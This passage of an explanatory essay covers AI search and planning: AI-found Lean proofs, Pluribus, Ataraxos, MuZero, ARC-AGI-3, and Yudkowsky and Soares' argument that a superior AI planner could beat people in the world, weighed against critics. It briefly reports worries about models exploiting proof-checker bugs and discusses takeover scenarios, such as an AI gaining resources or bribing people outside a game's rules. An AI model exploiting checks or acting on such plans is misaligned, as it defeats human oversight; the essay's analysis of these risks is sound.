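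Some of this difficulty may come from the way Claude wrote the proof. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). This version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length and has also passed several independent checks. Readable explanations are beginning to appear, so it is too early to say that people cannot understand the argument.

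Claude's proof was new to people, but they may also have been able to find one without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, says the proof uses a completely different approach and is credible, without major gaps. Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

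### What an exact checker leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. With the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because experts had agreed on the formal version beforehand. For the October manuscripts, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

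OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had a related problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two proofs.

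In November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the mathematical claims.

The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a brief spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. The checker he wrote, one of those used on the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

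A checker also doesn't help if nobody outside the company can run it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Whether a search like AlphaGo's found the proofs

The published accounts of the autumn results give few details of how the models found them. OpenAI said nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. The zeta result did not come from the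 standard procedure, so even the three-hour figure may not apply to it.

Alpöge has described steering Claude towards certain ideas over about six weeks, while Claude took on more and more of the mathematics until it "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge had clearly played a central role, and compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. These accounts support the claim that a person and a machine together found a proof nobody had known, but they do not show whether Claude compared alternatives as AlphaGo compares lines of play, or how far it would have got without him.

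Anthropic published more detail about an August result on the zeta function. Someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Over 54 hours, one copy of the model coordinated the work and did almost no mathematics itself. It sent other copies written briefs, each with a target, a list of earlier reports to read and usually a predicted outcome. In each brief, it also asked for a test on a similar function for which the hypothesis is false. An argument that also works for that function must contain a mistake, so the test can rule out a bad idea before anyone writes out a full proof.

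This is search in the broad sense, since the copies tried out lines of attack and the coordinator used their reports to plan the next ones. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not use a tree with visit counts and a value for each position. The search failed to prove the hypothesis, and the new result was an unplanned by-product. To measure how much such a search contributes, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problems with and without the coordinator, using the same total computation.

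## Games with hidden information, chance or unknown rules

TD-Gammon found an opening play that experts came to prefer, even though backgammon depends on dice. The odds of every roll are known, so a program can average over them, and both players see the result. Hidden cards or pieces make planning harder because the best move then depends on what the opponent believes, and those beliefs depend on what the player would have done with other cards.

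### Why ordinary search fails in poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and shared cards appear on the table in stages, with four rounds of betting. Suppose two players have reached the last round with 100 chips in the pot, and one of them bets another 100. To call, the opponent must risk 100 to win 200. If the bettor always holds the winning hand, the opponent should fold every time. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, so on average the opponent does no better by calling than by folding.

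Nobody can say whether a particular bluff was a good move without knowing how often the player bluffs. A strategy therefore has to be judged by the whole set of probabilities it gives to the possible moves, whereas in chess a single move can be judged on its own.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, show why a search like AlphaZero's goes wrong in games with hidden information. They imagine rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice hidden. If the second player picks each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero to the first player, so the search might choose rock every time. An opponent who noticed would switch to paper and always win. The values at the end of the search depend on how often the first player chooses each option, so the search can't treat them as fixed.

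### Pluribus at a table of professionals

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet as much as they have. It handles the hidden cards as follows:

1. *Learn a strategy for the whole game.* Pluribus plays against copies of itself. After a simulated hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned. Alternatives that would have done better become more likely in later hands. The result is a rough strategy called the *blueprint*.
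2. *Search during play.* After the first betting round, Pluribus looks for a better strategy for the situation it is in. It works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, given its play so far, and only then acts on the hand it has. This stops it from giving its cards away by betting only when they are good.
3. *Let the opponents adapt.* Where the search stops, each player can choose between four ways of continuing. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A predictable strategy scores badly, because some opponent can switch to a continuation that punishes it.

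Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

Thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, or about 480 in total. A big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game. Brown and Sandholm had adjusted the average to remove some of the luck, but its standard error was still 0.025. Their one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.028, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.055. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Together, the two results make luck an unlikely explanation, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

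Pluribus made *donk bets*, which experts had discouraged, far more often than professionals do. A donk bet opens a new betting round after the player ended the previous round by calling. Most players avoid it as a weak move, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed the program. Pluribus also used unusual bet sizes, Smithsonian magazine reports. Experts also advise most players against *limping*, which means entering the hand by matching the big blind without raising. Pluribus tried limping early in its self-play but gradually gave it up.

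Poker players already knew the donk bet, but Pluribus's play contradicted the advice about how often to use it. Brown and Sandholm did not measure how much these bets contributed to the winnings. They also did not compare Pluribus with its blueprint alone in these matches, so the donk bets may come more from self-play than from search during the game. Pluribus's designers had it consider at most 14 bet sizes at a time because it could not examine every whole-dollar amount.

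In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows a *Nash equilibrium* strategy will not lose on average if the players take turns in each position. This guarantee does not hold with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

### Stratego, with 10³³ possible arrangements

Pluribus can consider every hand because there are only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10 × 10 board, which allows over 10³³ arrangements. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game.

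Google DeepMind (2022) considered tree search impractical for Stratego, and its program DeepNash played without it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, who expected DeepNash to do very well at a World Championship. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 championship, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

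*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that does search. It learned entirely from self-play, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Before each move, a *belief network* generates likely identities for the hidden enemy pieces. For each move it considers, the program plays on from these guesses for 40 turns, counting both sides, and its value network scores the resulting positions. The program then raises the probabilities of moves with better average scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its network's original probabilities, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

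Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Neither result rules out the kind of weakness people found in KataGo, because an automated attacker can play millions of games in search of one.

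Sokota and colleagues also rated the program with different versions of its search.

| How Ataraxos chooses moves | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 2,095 |
| Full search, as used against Niemeijer | 2,218 |
| Search that guesses the hidden pieces as if the opponent had played at random | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the network's choices | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 rating points, equivalent to an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points from its search. Ratings understate differences in Stratego, where strong players have to act partly at random, but the network was clearly very strong by itself. In Barrage, a shorter version of the game with eight pieces a side, the network alone won 26 games against Niemeijer, lost 21 and drew three. With search it won 31, lost 14 and drew five, although by then he had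 already played 50 games against the same style.

Without the penalty, the program was 362 points weaker with search than without it. The program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, and Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the penalty exploited quirks in that network that other opponents did not share.

### What Stratego players noticed

Players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos was more likely than people to put valuable pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It used some bluffs that they thought far too risky, but used others sparingly. They found its pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. They also found some of its gambles arrogant and described it as "preternaturally lucky".

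Sokota and colleagues do not name the players who made these remarks, and most of the remarks compare how often the program and people make a given choice. People already knew about putting the flag in a corner and thought it was a poor choice. As with Pluribus, the program's success is a reason to reconsider that view, but nobody tested whether Ataraxos would have done worse with its flag elsewhere.

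Hidden information gives experts another way to misjudge a plan, because they may be unable to tell it from luck. A Go player judging a move can see the whole position, but a Stratego player who sees an attack that looks reckless succeed cannot tell whether the program guessed well, had worked out which piece was probably there, or was following a policy that fails one time in ten and succeeds otherwise.

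Search also seems unnecessary for superhuman play in at least one such game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They used plain self-play, making moves more likely if they led to wins. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, apparently without using a tree search to choose its moves.

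Brown and Sandholm note that programs had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat the programs after gaining experience against them. They suggest this happened because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

### MuZero learns what it needs to predict

All the programs so far had exact rules or an exact simulator to learn from and, if they searched, to search with. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches with a model that it has learned. Schrittwieser and colleagues built this model from three networks, which work together each time the program has to act:

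1. *Encode the situation.* The first network turns recent observations, such as the Go board or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*.
2. *Imagine an action.* The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward, such as points scored.
3. *Assess the result.* The third takes a hidden state and predicts the policy and the value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.
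4. *Search.* Monte Carlo tree search repeats steps 2 and 3 to grow a tree of hidden states.
5. *Act, observe and start again.* The program takes an action, sees what really happens and runs a new search from there.

To train its model, MuZero gives it a position from real play and the five actions that followed. After each action, MuZero compares the model's predictions of the policy, value and reward with their targets. In board games, the policy target is the share of the search's visits that each move received, and the value target is the final result, as in AlphaGo Zero's training. The reward target is the reward the program received.

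This training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board. The model can ignore any detail of the screen that never affects the score or the best action. It doesn't have to learn the rules in a form people would recognise, as long as its predictions lead to good choices.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and became slightly stronger in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with its learned model it played as well as a program using the exact rules even when both searched for up to ten seconds. A program can therefore plan at a superhuman level in Go without an exact model, provided it can first play the real game many times.

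MuZero also played 57 Atari video games. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best previous program in 42 of the games. Running more than about 100 simulations per move did not improve its play, and it played well even when it acted on its policy network alone. The published results give scores but do not describe whether the program used tactics that experienced players did not know.

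The original MuZero model predicted only one outcome for each action, so it could not represent a dice roll. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later work that extended the method to games of chance, and a project that used MuZero to control the data rate in video compression. In compression, as in the algorithm searches, a computer can measure whether a new choice is an improvement, but a smaller video file doesn't show whether an engineer would have thought of that choice.

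### Unfamiliar games with no instructions

MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of Atari play, whereas a person may need only a few minutes to work out what the buttons do in a new game. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether AI systems can learn that quickly. A system sees a grid, chooses an action and sees what changes. It isn't told the rules or the goal, and later levels add new complications. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark measures how efficiently a system explores, builds a model, infers the goal and plans.

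The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. At launch, a system's score on a level was

(human actions / system's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, it scored 1%. Thinking before an action costs nothing, so a system benefits from planning internally and loses points for trying everything.

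Scores rose quickly, partly because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

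ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the last two rows. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, so the model can build on previous work. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Retaining its earlier findings seems to have mattered much more than extra reasoning before each action.

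OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every customer, but not a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark. The distinction matters because an earlier model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had written for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar one.

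It is less certain how far the skill extends beyond this style of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on a separate, private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics and even stated the hidden rules before its first move. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The test's designer thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though it cannot show what Anthropic used for training.

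ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence about learning rules but almost none about strategies beyond human reach, because people solved every game in it. *VISTA* (2026) describes a later version of the scoring in which a system can earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the person it is compared with, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%, even if it completes every level. A perfect score therefore means roughly that the system learned and played as efficiently as a capable beginner.

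### Planning further ahead with a model that is partly wrong

A planner that has just worked out the rules will have some of them wrong. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of predicting 50 steps in a row correctly. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 95%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the planner look about ten times further ahead with the same reliability.

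In practice, a model's errors are seldom independent, because one error can take the model into a situation unlike anything it has learned from, where it makes more. Other errors are harmless because they don't affect the choice of action. MuZero's training concentrates on the predictions that affect that choice.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a limit on how much a planner can lose by using a model estimated from data. In their setting, a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount, where γ is between 0 and 1. A planner with γ at 0.9 looks about 10 steps ahead, and one with γ at 0.99 looks about 100. Let γ₀ be the value that defines the real task, and γ the value that the planner uses, which may be smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at most

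R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n]

R is the largest reward for one step, S the number of situations, and A the number of actions. The planner has observed each action n times in each situation. Π is the number of strategies that could be optimal for a planner using γ, depending on what the actions do.

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which vanishes when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the horizon. If γ₀ is 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the first term from 90R to zero but multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. Π grows as well. When γ is zero, the best strategy always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so normally only one strategy can be best. With ten situations and two actions, a long enough horizon means that at least 256 of the 1,024 strategies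 could be best, and a planner with little data can easily pick the wrong one. More data shrinks the second term, so the best horizon gets longer as the model improves.

The formula is far too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. In that small world, no planner can lose more than 100R, but at γ = 0.99 the second term does not fall below 100R until the planner has observed every action in every situation about 270,000 times. Jiang and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 randomly generated worlds of this size provide better evidence. With little data, planners often did best with a horizon shorter than the real one, and the best horizon grew as they received more data. This problem differs from lookahead pathology, which can occur even when the program knows the rules exactly.

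Replanning after every step makes a model's errors less harmful. A planner that follows a 50-step plan without revising it is exposed to every mistake in the plan. One that replans, as MuZero does, carries out only the first action, observes the true result and plans again from there. If its first plan was wrong about step 30, it replans 29 times before reaching that step, and each new plan can correct the mistake. However, replanning can't fix an irreversible mistake in the first action, or one that the model repeats in every new plan. Because a planner chooses the plan its model rates highest, it may even favour plans that exploit the model's errors, as Ataraxos did without its penalty.

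## The argument from games to planning in the world

A planner with a partly wrong model can still get the better of people whose models are worse. Anyone who expects AI systems to surprise people in the world as AlphaGo did in Go therefore needs to show only that such a system would plan better than people do, not that it would foresee everything. Yudkowsky has developed this argument in pieces over many years. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The pieces fit together roughly like this:

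1. If one planner is much better than another and their aims conflict, the better one will usually get its way. An observer can predict this without predicting its actions.
2. The observer can't predict the actions themselves, because anyone who could would plan just as well.
3. The world offers far more options than a board, so people have explored a smaller share of them.
4. Some of these options depend on facts that people don't know, so people wouldn't recognise them as good even if they saw them in advance.
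5. AI systems can become much better than people at planning in the world.

If all five are true, people who oppose such a system should expect to lose in a way they haven't thought of, and precautions against familiar plans won't protect them. Board games provide good evidence that a stronger player wins with moves its opponent can't predict, but they provide no evidence about facts that people don't know.

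### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player, the one that looked best to him. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because he expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

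His other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but is confident of reaching the airport wherever the drive begins. To be confident, the visitor has to believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

The example also assumes that the airport can be reached in time. Even the most skilled driver cannot cross a large city in two minutes. This condition is easy to overlook in chess, because the starting position is roughly balanced and the better player can usually find a way to win. In the real world, a goal may be impossible for anyone to achieve, and then skill makes no difference to the result.

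Kasparov's record is also a reason to expect him to win. Elo ratings predict results well because players meet many times under the same rules, and even then KataGo's rating did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack. No planner has a comparable record of beating people in the open world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting that one would win to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, but the prediction about ice is based on many observations of ice melting.

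Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how a surprising move should change an observer's expectations. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about each program's next move, but very different expectations about the result of the game. If the observer gives moves that lose at once a total probability of 1% on each turn, RandomBlue will play at least one of them in about a third of forty-move games.

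A very unlikely move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, because Deep Blue rated the move above the alternatives and has probably found something the observer missed. The same move from RandomBlue would probably be a blunder, because RandomBlue chose it at random.

This reasoning works if the program is stronger in positions of that kind. Many of AlphaGo's odd moves in the game it lost to Lee Sedol were mistakes, and so were KataGo's when it ignored the threat to its ring of stones. An observer who relied on the programs' general strength would have taken these mistakes for good moves. Surprise adds to the evidence only when there is an independent reason to trust the planner in that situation.

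Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove in *Unpredictability of AI* that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. But an overseer may not need such predictions, because some precautions work against whole classes of plans, including plans nobody has thought of, as long as the planner can't get around the precaution itself. For example, a time lock on a bank vault stops every plan that relies on a clerk opening the vault early, so the bank doesn't have to know which clerk a robber will threaten.

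### How much of the world people have explored

Arbital suggests that richer domains probably leave more room for strategies that people can't anticipate, and points out that every game takes place inside the real world. If a program playing tic-tac-toe could use its own transistors as a radio, it could get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent, though none of these options appears in the rules of the game. A chess player who badly wants to win can also go outside the rules, by bribing the referee or moving a piece while the opponent isn't looking.

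The most persuasive part of the argument is that people have had much less practice at most of what they do in the world than at games. Go professionals studied corner openings for centuries, on a board with 361 points, and programs still found sequences that the professionals adopted. Chess analysts misjudged endings with five pieces. In the world, nobody can fight the same war a thousand times or rerun an election with a different slogan. The clearest mistakes that the endgame tables exposed were in endings that players hardly ever reach, as one would expect if people overlook more where they practise less.

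More options don't necessarily mean more good ones, though. Most of the 325 empty points before move 37 were useless, and most things a person could do on a given morning probably are too. A larger space may contain more good plans that nobody has found, but each is also harder to find, because the planner may take far longer to try a good move with a low prior. Results from games don't show which effect is larger.

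People tend to concentrate their search where the rewards are high. In commerce, law and war, many have looked hard for an advantage and copied whatever worked. Overlooked plans are more likely where a new tool or discovery has only recently made them possible.

Facts that people don't know are a separate matter. Arbital's eleventh-century householder couldn't recognise an air conditioner, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Aztecs, who could not have known about guns when Spanish ships arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable as history, but the advantage in them came from generations of experiment and manufacture. An AI system would have to make its discoveries before it could use them, which might take laboratory work and time, and other people might notice.

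The argument is also stronger in some fields than in others. There could well be undiscovered ways of influencing people, but chemists know enough to rule out turning lead into gold with chemical reactions, however clever the planner.

### Properties of Go that the world lacks

In May 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to work out where else its method might succeed. In *AlphaGo, in context*, Karpathy (2017) listed seven properties of Go that had helped the program:

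1. Nothing is random, so the same moves always lead to the same position.
2. Both players can see everything.
3. The moves are separate options that a program can count, unlike the force a robot applies at a joint.
4. The game is its own perfect simulator, so a program knows exactly what each move does.
5. A game is fairly short, at about 200 actions.
6. The result is clear and quick to obtain, so a program can win and lose millions of times.
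7. There are large collections of human games to learn from.

He then imagined using AlphaGo's method in the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for robots that handle warehouse goods. A robot's motors carry out continuous commands imprecisely. The robot may have to look around for an item, and physics simulators model contact between objects poorly. If the program controls each small movement, one attempt can take far more than 200 actions, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a failure.

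Programs have succeeded without most of these properties, at least when only one or two were missing at a time. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and when it appeared that October, Karpathy added a note that 95% of his post still applied. TD-Gammon had handled dice in the 1990s, Pluribus later handled hidden cards, and MuZero learned its own simulator. But all of these programs could play an enormous number of times and find out each time how well they had done.

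Trials that are easy to repeat and give a clear result have been much harder to do without. In *Software 2.0* (November 2017), Karpathy expected learned programs to take over wherever "repeated evaluation is possible and cheap" and the right algorithm is hard to write by hand. That rule fits the later successes in mathematics and code better than his full list does, since Lean can check many attempted proofs in a row.

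In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, said that all the successes had come in settings that a computer could simulate perfectly. A simulation can teach a robot arm the basics, but screwing on a bottle cap takes real experience. In the same article, Noam Brown, one of the designers of Pluribus, said that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information.

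The computer scientist Pedro Domingos was more concerned about goals. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, was meant to engage people. By his account, it learned to post racist insults because they did this best, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A Go program can't make this kind of mistake because its only goal is to win under the rules.

Quanta Magazine also mentioned protein folding as a scientific problem that resembles a game. DeepMind later made a breakthrough on that problem, but with a network that learned mainly from known protein structures rather than from self-play. A success outside games is therefore not necessarily evidence that AlphaGo's kind of search works in the world.

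Five of these properties separate a political campaign from the tasks in which programs have done best.

| Task | Exact rules | Cheap trials | Clear result | Full information | Known actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes, with known odds | Yes | Yes, over many hands | No | Yes |
| Mathematics in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Yes | Yes, but too many to list |
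| Software | For the code, but not for its users | Usually | Only as far as the tests go | Partly | Mostly |
| Political campaign | No | No | On election day, but not for each decision | No | No |

A campaign can run experiments, but they are slow and need many people. Suppose a new message would raise support from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the campaign would need about 39,000 people who see the message and another 39,000 who don't. AlphaGo Zero played millions of training games in a few days, and each game had a definite winner.

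An election gives a single result for thousands of campaign decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Language models have a milder version of this problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* compares their training with AlphaGo's. Simple reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move. It is disputed whether language models plan by searching through alternatives or by reproducing plans like those in the human writing they learned from.

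People who run campaigns face the same difficulties. They can't repeat the election either, and they can read only a small part of what a language model has read about earlier ones. So the lack of these properties doesn't show that people would plan better than a machine. But a machine planning a campaign wouldn't have the millions of reliable trials that put AlphaGo so far ahead of people, and anyone who expects an equally large lead in politics would have to explain what else would produce it.

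A planner could try to replace those trials with simulated voters, but the search might exploit errors in the simulation, as Ataraxos did without its penalty. A message that works on simulated voters would therefore still need testing on real ones.

### Listing the options in advance

*The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage, raises a more basic difficulty. In Savage's theory, people choose between actions by considering the consequence of each action in every state the world might be in. One of his examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Three actions and two states give six consequences, which range from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs spoiled.

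Savage called a restricted problem of this kind a *small world*. He thought it would be ridiculous to apply the method to life as a whole by foreseeing everything that might happen and choosing one plan to cover it all. He thought nobody could follow the method literally even to plan a picnic or play chess.

The cook's problem is small only because the description leaves things out. The guests may be late, or one of them may not eat eggs, and the cook could also order a pizza. If the best action isn't on the list, searching through the others won't find it. The rules of Go supply the complete list of moves, but planners in the world have to think of the options themselves, which is a different skill from comparing them.

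Chess programs are a partial answer to Savage, since they play superbly without considering every possibility, and people plan good picnics without doing so. The lack of a list of possible actions is also less of an obstacle with language models, which can propose actions that no programmer wrote down. They can even write the rules of an unfamiliar game as code and leave the search to other software, although the search then depends on how accurate those rules are.

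A machine that can propose actions in ordinary language might well come up with more good ones than people do. AlphaGo's results aren't evidence either way, because the rules of Go determined every move it could choose.

### What no planner can foresee

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), argue from chess that superior intelligence is not omnipotence. Handicap matches support this, since an extra rook is about enough for a strong human player with plenty of time to hold off Leela. Even perfect play cannot force a win from a drawn position.

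Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, because their argument requires only that the system be good enough to beat people. A chess player with an extra rook also knows from the first move who the opponent is, but a system in the world might gain resources for some time before anyone tried to stop it. Its starting position could therefore be a poor guide to its position when they did.

Other limits come from the world and would apply even without an opponent. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict some things people care about, even with unlimited ability to think. One of its examples is the behaviour of the human brain. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through the simpler case of a ball bouncing off a series of disks.

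Let R be the distance between the centre of the ball and the centre of the disk when they touch, and let b be how far off-centre the ball's path is. The ball leaves the disk at the same angle as it arrived. If b is uncertain by a small amount db, the ball's new direction is uncertain by

2 · db / √(R² − b²)

radians, which is never less than 2 · db / R. If the next disk is a distance L away, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows to at least about (2L / R) · db by the time it gets there. The calculation assumes that the ball's initial velocity is known exactly, and any doubt about that would make prediction harder still.

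With R at 2 cm and L at 10 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by about ten. An initial error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a centimetre after four bounces, enough to send the ball off the next disk in a completely different direction. An initial error the width of an atom would grow to a centimetre after eight. Aiming ten thousand times more accurately therefore makes only four more bounces predictable, and thinking harder about the same measurement doesn't make any more predictable.

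Good pinball players wait until the ball comes back within reach and then use the flippers, rather than trying to predict eight bounces. Similarly, someone driving to the airport doesn't need to know in advance which traffic lights will be red.

Unpredictability is therefore a greater problem for long, exact plans than for flexible ones. A plan like the 262-move win, in which one mistake can forfeit victory, would be nearly worthless in a world as unpredictable as a pinball table. Plans that work in such a world tend to rely on general advantages such as money, allies and spare time. People already know about these advantages, although they might not foresee how a planner would get or use them.

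A further reply, made in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, is that AI could still predict substantially better than people, even though there are real limits to prediction. There is evidence that most people, at least, are well below those limits. In a series of tournaments that began in 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified a small group of "superforecasters" who kept predicting world events better than other participants.

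### Whether people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that in some important tasks the best people have little room left to improve. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) starts from the point that what people can do depends on their tools, which now include AI, as well as on their biology. If a dangerous system had human opponents, they would have computers too, so a contest between a machine and an unaided person is weak evidence of who would win.

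Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can plan very well and still lack the access or resources to carry out its plans. This is an objection to the idea that the better planner usually gets its way, and the handicap matches partly support this objection.

They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they expect this in relatively few real-world tasks. They argue that many other tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that remains however good the planner is, because the events are partly random. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own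 self-interest.

A small calculation shows what it means for a forecaster to be near the limit. Suppose an event has probability p, and the forecaster gives it probability q. A common penalty is the squared error (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

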